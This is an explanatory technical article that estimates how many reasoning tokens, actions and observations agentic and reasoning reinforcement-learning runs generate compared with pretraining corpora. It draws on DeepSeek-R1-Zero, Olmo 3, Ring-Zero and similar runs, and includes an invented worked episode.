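# Reasoning tokens, actions and observations in agentic reinforcement learning, compared with pretraining tokens

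## What is counted and why

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error while the model uses tools. The model runs commands, edits files or searches the web, receives the results, and continues until it finishes a task or runs out of turns. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict trillions of words of text, most of it written by people. "Reinforcement learning data" includes the text the model writes for itself while working out what to do, the calls it sends to its tools, and the replies the tools return. Readers cannot tell from a single total for all three how much of the training consisted of taking actions and seeing the results.

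### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A token is the unit in which a language model handles text: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark. In English a token comes to roughly three quarters of a word. During pretraining the model receives a passage and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program looks up the token that really follows and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token likelier next time. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, training minimises

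loss = − Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Pretraining tokens are the tokens of recorded text that developers train a model to predict before any reinforcement learning. The loss at each token falls as the model gives that token a higher probability, from about 1.39 at a probability of 0.25 to 0.69 at 0.5. Training uses the loss at every token to correct the model, and the model's predictions never change the text.

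Reinforcement learning has no passage to copy. Developers supply tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the model produces the attempts; the method "finds its own data", as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. One attempt at one task, from the prompt to the final answer or stop, is an episode (papers also say rollout or trajectory). Many developers use group sampling, which means running several episodes on the same task so that their scores can be compared. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), the account by a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou of how it trained an agent with 8 billion parameters, gives the arithmetic. In the team's main setting, an episode earns a reward R of 1 if it completes the task in the correct format and 0 otherwise. For a group of G episodes, the program then computes an "advantage" for each:

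advantage of episode i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In a group of eight episodes where two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two successes and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the six failures. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. Each episode gets one score, even though it may run to many thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides a target at every token.

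This kind of trial and error works only if the model sometimes succeeds. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, pretraining enables the model to generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then selects and strengthens the good ones.

### The agent's loop

In the simplest case, the model writes once and a program grades the answer. Most of what the model writes may be a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) traces recent progress in such models mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards the lines of thought leading to correct answers. Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes for itself, which never reach an environment. A model that solves mathematics problems by reasoning alone can produce billions of them in training without receiving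 any reply.

*Agentic RL* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how an agent alternates between writing text and receiving results. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for calling them. The model writes, usually some reasoning and then a call, and generation stops when it produces the marker that closes the call. A surrounding program, the harness, reads the call, executes it and appends the result to the model's context. Then the model resumes writing. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, when a set of tests passes, or when the episode reaches a limit on the number of steps. Because a call can change the environment (delete a file, alter a database entry), each episode needs its own isolated copy, even when several episodes attempt the same task.

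An action is one call the model sends to an environment, such as a shell command, a file edit, a search or a click. An observation is what the environment returns, such as command output, file contents or a web page. A turn is one stretch of model output that ends in an action or a final answer, plus the resulting observation, if any. Observations stay in the model's context, but developers usually don't train the model to predict them, as *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) notes.

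The literature does not use the terms "reasoning", "action" and "observation" consistently, and the differences affect any count. *EnvRL* (2026) writes an episode as a chain of observations and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T). This notation comes from classical reinforcement learning and has no separate symbol for reasoning. *Klear-AgentForge* defines two kinds of action, generated text and tool calls, so private reasoning also counts as an action. Wolfe points out that at the lowest level every sampled token is an action. By that definition, a model that wrote a billion tokens of algebra has taken a billion actions, but it has taken none if only calls to an environment count.

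### The argument behind the counting

The interest in these numbers comes from an argument about causation. A record shows which events occurred together, but generally not what would happen if someone changed one of them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows formally that, when a learner sees only part of an environment, one can construct another environment that generates exactly the same records but responds differently to interventions, so no amount of recorded data is enough to distinguish the two.

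Suppose the maintainers of a software project clear a cache only on days when the build is already misbehaving. Cache-clearing and broken builds appear together in their logs, but a learner cannot tell from the logs alone whether the clearing contributes to the breakage. A learner that can clear the cache on a good day and see what happens is better able to tell. This is interventional experience, in which a learner sees what follows from its own actions instead of reading a record that others made.

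Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks the difference is decisive. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objected that predicting the next token and updating on the surprise is surely prediction. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model ought to say, not what the world will give back: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

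Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the knowledge obtainable from human data is nearing its limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that the data agents generate by interacting with an environment will eventually far exceed the human data used in today's systems. Their example is AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs. It started from around a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. But AlphaProof is a specialized system that started with little data. A general language model starts with trillions of tokens, and the experience it gathers in reinforcement learning may not come close to that amount.

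The premise that models cannot learn about causes from text has become somewhat weaker. Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the modern theory of causation, told Mackenzie (2023) that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He had not allowed for training text that contains causal information, such as a chemistry textbook that reports experiments and their results.

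Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, go further and argue that a learner can pick up how to experiment from records alone. Their simplest test used five variables whose hidden causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used what it had found to maximise a chosen variable. The learner was trained only to imitate recordings of the expert, and in all of those recordings one variable, D, never influenced another, E. The researchers then let the learner act in new environments where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the unfamiliar link and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. A 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word managed something similar after seeing a few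 worked examples with explanations.

Two conditions limit the result. The learner must be able to intervene at test time, since it discovers the particular causal links only then, and Lampinen and colleagues state that passive learning is inherently limited. The recordings were also unusually good, because the expert tried every variable systematically, which people who write on the internet seldom do. Still, the experiment narrows the dispute to how much acting a model needs and how much it gets, since hardly anyone denies that acting teaches something. Lampinen and colleagues remarked in 2023 that the vast majority of a language model's learning took place in passive pretraining. Agentic reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage of training, and it supplies interventional experience, but perhaps very little compared with pretraining. Counting tokens can show how little, though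 what the ratio implies for the argument is a separate question.

### An invented episode

The following episode and its token counts are invented. A small software library has a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. One test fails because the function wrongly accepts 1900. The agent receives a 400-token prompt containing its instructions, the list of tools and the task, and repairs the function in six turns. Figures in brackets are token counts.

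| Turn | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan to reproduce the failure (60) | Run the failing test (20) | Error message with the line that raised it (450) |
| 2 | Guess at the function responsible (110) | Open the source file (25) | Contents of the file (1,400) |
| 3 | Diagnosis: the code accepts every year divisible by four (320) | Search for other uses of the function (30) | Five matching lines (150) |
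| 4 | Working-out of the rule for century years (180) | Edit the function (130) | Confirmation of the edit (40) |
| 5 | Note that other tests might now break (40) | Run the whole test suite (20) | Summary: all tests pass (260) |
| 6 | Check that nothing remains to do (50) | None; final answer to the user | None |
| **Total** | **760 tokens** | **5 calls (225 tokens)** | **2,300 tokens** |

The 80-token final answer is not counted in any of the three columns because the model wrote it for a reader and no environment replied to it. The six turns therefore contain five actions.

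The model wrote 760 + 225 + 80 = 1,065 tokens. Models write action tokens as well as reasoning tokens, so a published figure for "generated tokens" or "response length" normally includes both. Adding action tokens to such a figure would count them twice.

Actions are counted individually rather than in tokens, because the length of a call is a poor guide to how much the model did. The edit in turn 4 is more than six times as long as the command that runs the tests in turn 5, yet each produced one reply. If the agent had rewritten the entire file, the call might have run to 1,500 tokens, but it would still have been one action with one result. Observations are counted in tokens because their length does reflect how much came back. One turn returned 40 tokens of confirmation, and another returned 1,400 tokens of source code. Reasoning is also counted in tokens, since it has no larger natural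 unit. Using tokens for reasoning and observations also allows a direct comparison with pretraining, while actions have to be compared as a number of pretraining tokens per action.

Calls are an imperfect unit because their number depends on the tools as well as the task. *Klear-AgentForge* reports that the model Claude Sonnet 4 needed an average of 79.1 turns on a standard set of software repairs when its only tool was a command line. With an added tool for replacing text in a file, it needed 67.3 turns, 15% fewer, and solved slightly more of the problems (67.0% against 64.9%).

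The model works from the whole history at each turn, so the source file that arrives in turn 2 is still in the input in turns 3 to 6. Counting each token only when it first appears gives 3,765 tokens for the episode, including the prompt. Adding up the full input at every turn gives 13,710. Only the first count is comparable with the size of a pretraining corpus. Adding up the input tokens logged for each model call gives a number closer to the second.

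### From one episode to a training run

For a whole run the totals follow by multiplication:

- Episodes = training steps × tasks per step × episodes per task
- Actions = episodes × mean actions per episode
- Observation tokens = actions × mean reply length
- Reasoning tokens = episodes × mean reasoning tokens per episode

A training step here is one round of sampling followed by a model update. Suppose a run has 500 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 8 episodes per task, and every episode resembles the invented one. The run then contains 500 × 64 × 8 = 256,000 episodes and, at 5 actions per episode, 1.28 million actions. The replies to those actions average 2,300 ÷ 5 = 460 tokens, so the run has about 589 million observation tokens. It also has about 195 million reasoning tokens.

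Developers sometimes generate more episodes than they train on. The Kuaishou team samples episodes for one number of tasks and updates the model on a smaller number, so the same run has two episode counts. Some runs don't compare groups of episodes. Wolfe quotes the developers of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, who switched to a method that learns from individual episodes, partly because software splits very long episodes into pieces when it condenses the earlier history to save room. Counting the pieces would overstate the number of episodes.

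The averages matter even more because episode lengths are so uneven. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports, in bands, the number of turns in 859,176 recorded agent runs that its developers gathered as training text. The median run has between six and ten turns, as do 16% of all runs, but 17% have a single turn and about 14% have more than fifty. Estimated from the midpoint of each band, the mean is roughly 23 turns, and the runs longer than fifty turns contain about half of all the turns. Using the median in the formula instead of the mean would therefore give less than half the true total. The developers filtered and rebalanced these runs, so 23 is not an estimate of the mean episode length in anyone's reinforcement learning.

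### The pretraining yardstick

The usual point of comparison is DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pretraining corpus at 14.8 trillion tokens. This corpus is also convenient because it is about as close to recorded text as a modern corpus comes. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it consisted only of plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text deliberately added.

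Some open models of 2026 were pretrained on fewer tokens than this, and others on more. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 8.2 trillion tokens of pretraining for the Korean model A.X K2, and roughly another 0.3 trillion for the stages after it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean developer Upstage, reports a mixture of 10 trillion tokens refined from a pool of 20 trillion, though the model also inherited some parameters from a predecessor. NVIDIA used 20 trillion for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the largest of these figures, with 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's smaller Flash model and 33 trillion for Pro.

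People did not write all of this text. NVIDIA's mixture contains synthetic web text, questions that another language model generated from encyclopedia articles, and examples in the style of a chatbot's training data. Some developers also add recordings of agents at work. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* includes 39.4 billion tokens of these recordings, which the model learns to predict in a stage between ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning. The recordings are full of actions and observations, but they belong on the pretraining side of the comparison because another model took the actions and the model in training only learns to predict the text.

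The invented run has one observation token for about every 25,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus, one reasoning token for every 76,000, and one action for every 11.6 million. The observation figure would be about 14,000 with A.X K2's corpus and about 56,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

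## Reasoning tokens in training without an environment

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without tools, giving each single answer a score. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first training it on worked examples. Most leading developers have published little about how they trained their reasoning models, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives nearly every number needed to count the reasoning tokens.

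### The settings of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions, and the model answered each question 16 times:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 answers

DeepSeek also states that each round of sampling produced 8,192 answers. The training program split these into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once on each batch. A caption in the paper defines a step as a single update, so the run had 650 rounds of 16 steps each, which again gives 5.3 million answers. Treating each step as a full round would make the total 16 times too large.

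DeepSeek says the R1-Zero run made 1.6 passes through its training questions, which implies a set of about 208,000, but the reasoning questions described in the paper add up to fewer than 90,000. If both the 1.6 and the description are right for R1-Zero, the run produced only about 2.25 million answers, and the totals below are more than double what they should be. The description may instead apply to the later R1 model.

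The length of the answers is harder to pin down, because DeepSeek shows it only as a curve. The paper does state the maximum: 32,768 tokens per answer up to step 8,200, and 65,536 after that. If every answer had run to the maximum, the total would have been

8,200 × 512 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 512 × 65,536 ≈ 211 billion tokens

or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus. That is a firm ceiling for this number of steps, and the real total was much lower.

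A low estimate uses a reading of the curve by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and data behind AI models. From the first version of the paper, Erdil estimated that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens by the end. Assuming 4,000 tokens per answer up to step 8,200 and 8,000 after that gives a total of 26 billion tokens.

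Similar runs provide a high estimate. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, reports that answers settled at around 9,000 tokens in a run with a limit of 24,000 and around 5,000 in a run with a limit of 16,000. Both are about a third of the limit, and a third of 211 billion is about 70 billion. This estimate is probably too high for R1-Zero, because its answers were only hundreds of tokens long at first.

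DeepSeek did publish average lengths for a related set of answers. To prepare data for R1, its researchers sampled answers from a partly trained version of that model and kept the correct, readable ones. The resulting examples averaged 6,094 tokens in mathematics and 7,436 in code. If R1-Zero's answers were that long, it would have generated 32 to 40 billion tokens, well inside the range.

So R1-Zero generated roughly 26 to 70 billion reasoning tokens during training, including the short final answers. That is between 0.17% and 0.48% of the pretraining corpus. This training raised the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

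### Checking the count against the hardware

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same GPUs (41,000 GPU-hours), and creating its supervised training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, according to the developer's paper as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). All the later work on reasoning therefore added 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.3%, and R1-Zero alone added 3.6%.

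R1-Zero's share of GPU time is thus roughly 8 to 20 times its share of tokens. In pretraining, a GPU can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate an answer one token at a time, which leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused, and the training program must then process the finished answer again to update the model. In its comparison of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumes that developers achieve 15–35% of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed in pretraining but 5–20% in reinforcement learning.

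R1-Zero seems to have done no better than the bottom of that range. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and Erdil estimates that generating a token and learning from it takes about eight arithmetic operations per parameter. For 26 to 70 billion tokens, the total is about 0.8 to 2.1 × 10²² operations, or 2–6% of what 512 H800s could do in 198 hours at full 16-bit speed. Either the answers were longer than estimated here, or the GPUs spent much of their time waiting.

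In reinforcement learning, the GPUs that update the model often wait while other GPUs generate answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that they were idle about 75% of the time in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 32B Think, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. That stage processed about 18.7 billion tokens. Dividing this by the 96,561 GPU-hours used for all the post-training specific to the model gives about 54 tokens per second per GPU. The estimate for R1-Zero is 71 to 193 tokens per second per GPU. The hardware and models differ, but the rates are close enough to make the R1-Zero range believable.

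R1-Zero's tokens contributed only indirectly to R1's training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1-Zero's base model on a few thousand examples derived largely from R1-Zero's answers, then ran two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage had 1,700 steps, but the paper gives no step count for the first. If R1 generated tokens at the same rate per GPU-hour as R1-Zero, its 41,000 GPU-hours would have produced another 10 to 28 billion tokens.

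### The estimate of two trillion

Shortly after R1's release in January 2025, Erdil published a much larger estimate, that its reinforcement learning had generated about 2 trillion tokens and used about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 20% of the compute for pretraining. Later in 2025, an Epoch AI article on how far reasoning training could grow used these numbers as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's o3 was a tenfold scale-up from o1.

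The first version of DeepSeek's paper did not state how many questions or answers went into each step, so Erdil took both numbers from the company's earlier work. DeepSeek supplied the missing settings in the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that this version updated the January preprint.

| | Erdil's estimate | Published settings |
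|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 | 32 × 16 = 512 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,800 to 13,200 (estimated) |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 26 to 70 billion |

Erdil's estimates of the number of steps and the average length were slightly low. The overestimate came entirely from the number of answers per step, which was 128 times too high. Erdil had named this number as the biggest source of uncertainty, but gave a twofold overestimate as the example.

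The GPU-hours alone rule out 2 trillion tokens. R1-Zero had about 365 million GPU-seconds, so it would have needed to generate and learn from 5,500 tokens per second on each GPU. DeepSeek's pretraining, which involves no generation, took about 180,000 H800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, updating the model on 2 trillion already generated tokens would have taken 360,000 GPU-hours, more than three times what the entire R1-Zero run used.

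Erdil's cost estimate was much closer to the real figure than the token count was. Erdil estimated that all the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million, and DeepSeek later reported $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The token count was 30 to 80 times too high, but Erdil had also assumed that reinforcement learning would use the GPUs as efficiently as pretraining did. It was far less efficient, so the two errors partly cancelled. With the published settings, the 20% share of pretraining compute falls to between 0.2% and 0.7% measured in operations, or about 4% measured in GPU-hours.

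### Two other early models

Epoch AI also worked out figures for two other reasoning models of 2025. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters, for 90 steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each:

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

The 10,000 figure is the visual midpoint of a graph and may not be the true average. Even if the true average were twice that, R1-Zero would still have generated at least 25 times as many tokens in total. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. Phi-4-reasoning needed so little reinforcement learning because Microsoft had first trained it to imitate reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. The count excludes those tokens, although o3-mini's own reinforcement learning helped produce them.

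The published figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, is 140,000 H100 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI assumed that the GPUs ran at 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, under 1% of the compute for pretraining the original Llama model. At eight operations per parameter per token, that would be 74 billion tokens. If the GPUs ran at the 2–6% estimated for R1-Zero, it would be 5 to 15 billion. So even an exact count of GPU-hours can leave the number of tokens uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

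### Open models from late 2025 on

Several later open models are documented in enough detail to repeat at least part of the calculation. Olmo 3 32B Think has the most direct figure, because Morrison and colleagues report how many tokens the training program processed. The total, 18.7 billion, is 0.34% of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain the base model, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). It excludes any answers that the program discarded before an update. The counted answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so there were at most about 1.9 million. The post-training specific to this model took 8.6% as many GPU-hours as training the base model, a share about 25 times as large as the share in tokens.

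The institute then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 32B Think. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than all the post-training that Morrison and colleagues measured, so their total must exclude at least part of it. If their total excludes all of it, and the model kept generating tokens at the same rate, reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 processed about 41 billion tokens, 0.7% as many as in pretraining.

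The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small, 8-billion-parameter model from the American company Zyphra, trained on 128 questions per step with 16 answers to each. The first stage of reinforcement learning had 232 steps with a median answer of about 17,600 tokens, and the second had 400 steps with reasoning of around 50,000 tokens per answer. That comes to about 8 billion tokens in the first stage and 41 billion in the second. Three more stages followed, so the model probably wrote as many reasoning tokens as R1-Zero did, although its first two stages produced only a quarter as many answers.

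The settings in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, give only an upper limit on the number of tokens generated. One run had 500 steps of 4,096 answers with at most 16,384 tokens each, and another had 100 steps with at most 40,960 tokens per answer. Together they generated at most about 50 billion tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes training on competitive programming with 16 problems per step, 32 answers per problem and a limit of 90,000 tokens per answer. One pass through its roughly 10,000 problems could generate up to 29 billion tokens.

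The largest of these runs also has the most ambiguous token count. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the R1-Zero recipe to a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The first of three stages of reinforcement learning lasted 3,600 steps. The length limit started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. The team sampled 16 answers per question, with a "batch size" of 512 and a "minibatch size" of 32. If those sizes count questions, each round had 8,192 answers and each update used 512, as in R1-Zero. Assuming answers averaged a third of the limit, the stage used 13 billion tokens if a step is an update and 206 billion if it is a round. If every answer reached the limit, the totals would be 39 and 617 billion. DeepSeek counted updates as steps, which favours the same reading here, but a step could still be a round.

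Academic runs are smaller. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 460 steps, with 128 questions per step and 8 answers to each question. The median answer length rose from 521 to 3,917 tokens, so the model probably generated fewer than 2 billion tokens in total.

The last column of the table gives the ratio of each run's tokens to the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining corpus. The models had different pretraining corpora, so the column is for comparing the runs with one another, and only R1-Zero's ratio is to the model's own corpus.

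| Run | Answers | Tokens per answer | Reasoning tokens | Share of 14.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 4,800 to 13,200 | 26–70 billion | 0.17–0.48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 46,080 | about 10,000 | 0.46 billion | 0.003% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | at most 1.9 million | over 10,000 | 18.7 billion | 0.13% |
| ZAYA1-8B, two of five stages | 1.3 million | 17,600, then 50,000 | 49 billion | 0.33% |
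| Mellum2, two runs | 2.5 million | at most 16,384 or 40,960 | at most 50 billion | at most 0.34% |
| Ring-Zero, first stage | 1.8 or 29 million | about 7,000 | 13 or 206 billion | 0.09 or 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 471,040 | 521 rising to 3,917 | under 2 billion | about 0.01% |

These totals cover only the final runs. Developers also generate many tokens in experiments and failed attempts. Morrison and colleagues attribute 91–93% of the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning to such development work. The developers learned about training from the discarded runs, but the tokens from those runs did not update the released model.

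A larger total also does not mean that a model has learned proportionately more. In the Qwen3-4B run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50–54% after about 150. The remaining 310 steps, two-thirds of the run, generated most of the tokens. When Tang and colleagues compared length limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on a smaller model, answers under the higher limit were nearly twice as long on average, but the reward was only marginally better. They also found that answers to easy questions kept growing during training, even when the model was already getting them right. They attribute this growth to a training objective that gives every token equal weight and so favours long answers.

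### One score per answer

This kind of training gives the model very little feedback, however long it reasons. For a mathematics question, DeepSeek's program compared the final answer with a reference and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. The model never read either reward as text. After it had finished writing, the program used the rewards to compute the advantage of each answer within its group of 16.

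The number of observation tokens is therefore zero. The number of actions depends on whether submitting an answer counts as one. It did not count in the previous section's invented episode, and by that rule R1-Zero took no actions. If it does count, R1-Zero took one action per answer, or 5.3 million in the run. That is one for every 2.8 million pretraining tokens, a higher rate than the invented agent run's one for every 11.6 million. This comparison makes R1-Zero look better than it should, because a call in the invented run returned 460 tokens on average, which the model could use to decide what to do next, while R1-Zero's answers returned a score that the model never saw.

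The scores also carry little information in total. If both rewards are all-or-nothing, each answer yields at most two bits, so 5.3 million answers yield at most 10.6 million bits, or about 1.3 megabytes. Producing those answers takes tens of billions of reasoning tokens. Partial credit would add a little more information.

Programming questions come closest to an exception, because the model's code is run against a set of tests. In DeepSeek's training data, these questions included contest problems and bugs from real software projects. The run might have produced an error message, a wrong output or a list of failed tests, which an agent could have read and acted on, but in this set-up the model received only a score.

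Two other ways of scoring leave the count unchanged, because the model being trained still receives a number. In the later stages of Ring-Zero, a second language model judged whether answers were correct, because answers to the harder questions could take several valid forms. For general requests, DeepSeek scored R1 with models trained to predict which replies people would prefer.

Longer reasoning increases the number of tokens per score. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, R1-Zero's answers became much longer, but each answer still received one score. In the first two stages of ZAYA1-8B's training, the reasoning per score grew from about 17,600 tokens to about 50,000. A developer could increase the reasoning tokens in such a run tenfold without adding any actions or observations.

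## How one agent episode divides into reasoning, actions and observations

The proportions of reasoning, actions and observations in an agent's episode depend on the task, the tools and the limits developers set. Most published measurements come from agents taking benchmarks or serving users. A few come from training, and DeepSeek published the most detailed of these.

### Episodes from DeepSeek's agent training

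In *DualPath*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a system for running agents faster. To test it, they collected 1,500 episodes from DeepSeek's production runs of agentic reinforcement learning, in three sets of 500. Each set had a different limit on the context, the text a model can take into account at once.

| Average | 32K-token limit | 48K-token limit | 64K-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
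| Turns per episode | 60 | 106 | 157 |
| Tokens appended per turn | 608 | 474 | 429 |
| Tokens generated per turn | 148 | 172 | 176 |
| Total tokens per episode | 28,639 | 42,607 | 55,958 |
| Length of the context | 17,183 | 25,120 | 32,721 |

Appended tokens are added between stretches of model output. Most are observations, but some are user messages and probably the opening prompt. Generated tokens are everything the model writes, so a single figure counts both reasoning and actions. At about one call per turn, these episodes contain roughly 60 to 157 actions, while the invented episode in the first section had five. The replies in that episode, at 460 tokens each, were about the right length.

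Multiplying the averages per turn by the number of turns does not give the totals. In the last column, 157 turns of 605 tokens would be about 95,000 tokens, more than the context can hold. A likely reason is that each episode counts equally in the averages, and short episodes have more appended text per turn because they spread the opening prompt over fewer turns.

The exact proportions are therefore uncertain, but observations account for between half and four-fifths of the new tokens in these episodes. If appended and generated text both shrink by the same factor to fit the totals, appended text makes up 71–80% of an episode. If the model writes 148 to 176 tokens every turn and only the appended text shrinks, it makes up 51–69%.

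*In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines real users' sessions with several 2026 systems, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In these sessions too, tool observations took up the largest share of the context and kept growing as the agents worked.

The average episode in each of DeepSeek's sets fills 85–90% of the permitted context, so many episodes probably ended because they reached the limit. If so, the number of actions per episode depends partly on the limit the developer chose. Episodes with a 64K limit had, on average, more than two and a half times as many turns as those with a 32K limit, though the sets may contain different tasks.

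### Shorter episodes in benchmarks

Benchmark runs are often much shorter. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studied 120 episodes in which three agents tried to repair software. The episodes averaged about 24 iterations, or 2,822 in total, and each iteration consisted of a thought, an action and a result. RepairAgent averaged 34 iterations, OpenHands 29 and AutoCodeRover only 6. RepairAgent was capped at 40 iterations, and its failed attempts averaged 40 while its successful ones averaged 22. Applying the overall average of 24 to a training run like DeepSeek's would undercount the actions by a factor of about 2.5 to 7.

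*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, also found wide differences. It analysed 64,380 benchmark runs by 126 combinations of a language model and a framework, the software that supplies the model's tools and workflow. It sorted the combinations into five groups by behaviour, and the median number of turns ranged from 10 to 44 across the groups. Within one simple framework, weak models stopped early while strong ones continued for more than 40 turns.

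A turn can also contain several actions. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle requests in simulated businesses such as hotels, banks and clinics, with a second language model playing the customer. They defined a turn as one exchange with the customer, during which the agent may send several messages and make several tool calls. They measured the number of turns, agent messages and tool calls in the episodes generated during reinforcement learning. All three distributions had long tails, with a minority of episodes using tools far more than the rest. There were more messages than turns, so counting one action per turn would undercount the actions.

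### Dividing what the model writes

*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports how versions of the open models Gemma and Qwen divided their generated text between reasoning and actions when running five workloads. With reasoning switched on, reasoning made up 46–68% of Gemma's output and 29–41% of Qwen's. Tool calls made up 51–64% of Qwen's output on four of the five workloads. With reasoning switched off, tool calls made up 88–98% of Gemma's output and 70–82% of Qwen's, and the rest was messages to the user.

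In DeepSeek's training, an episode in the 64K set has 16,000 to 28,000 generated tokens, depending on how one reconciles the averages. If the percentages above apply and 29–68% of those tokens were reasoning, the episode had roughly 5,000 to 19,000 reasoning tokens, or 30 to 120 per turn. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated an estimated 4,800 to 13,200 tokens for a single answer, so the agent may have reasoned about as much in total, but in short passages between 157 replies. If DeepSeek trained the agent with reasoning switched off, the number of reasoning tokens would be close to zero.

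The tools affect the split as much as the model does. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) compares figures for two versions of a production system that investigates alarms, in which a main agent delegates work to a second one. One version had to write new code for each investigation, and the other could call ready-made tools.

| Output tokens per alarm | Without ready-made tools | With ready-made tools |
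|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 5,493 (37%) | 3,131 (50%) |
| Text | 1,794 (12%) | 1,426 (23%) |
| Code, including tool calls | 7,711 (51%) | 1,668 (27%) |
| Total | 14,998 | 6,225 |

The code, which roughly corresponds to the action tokens, shrank by 78% because a short tool call now did the same work as a long program. Thinking also fell, by 43%, but its share of the output rose from about a third to half.

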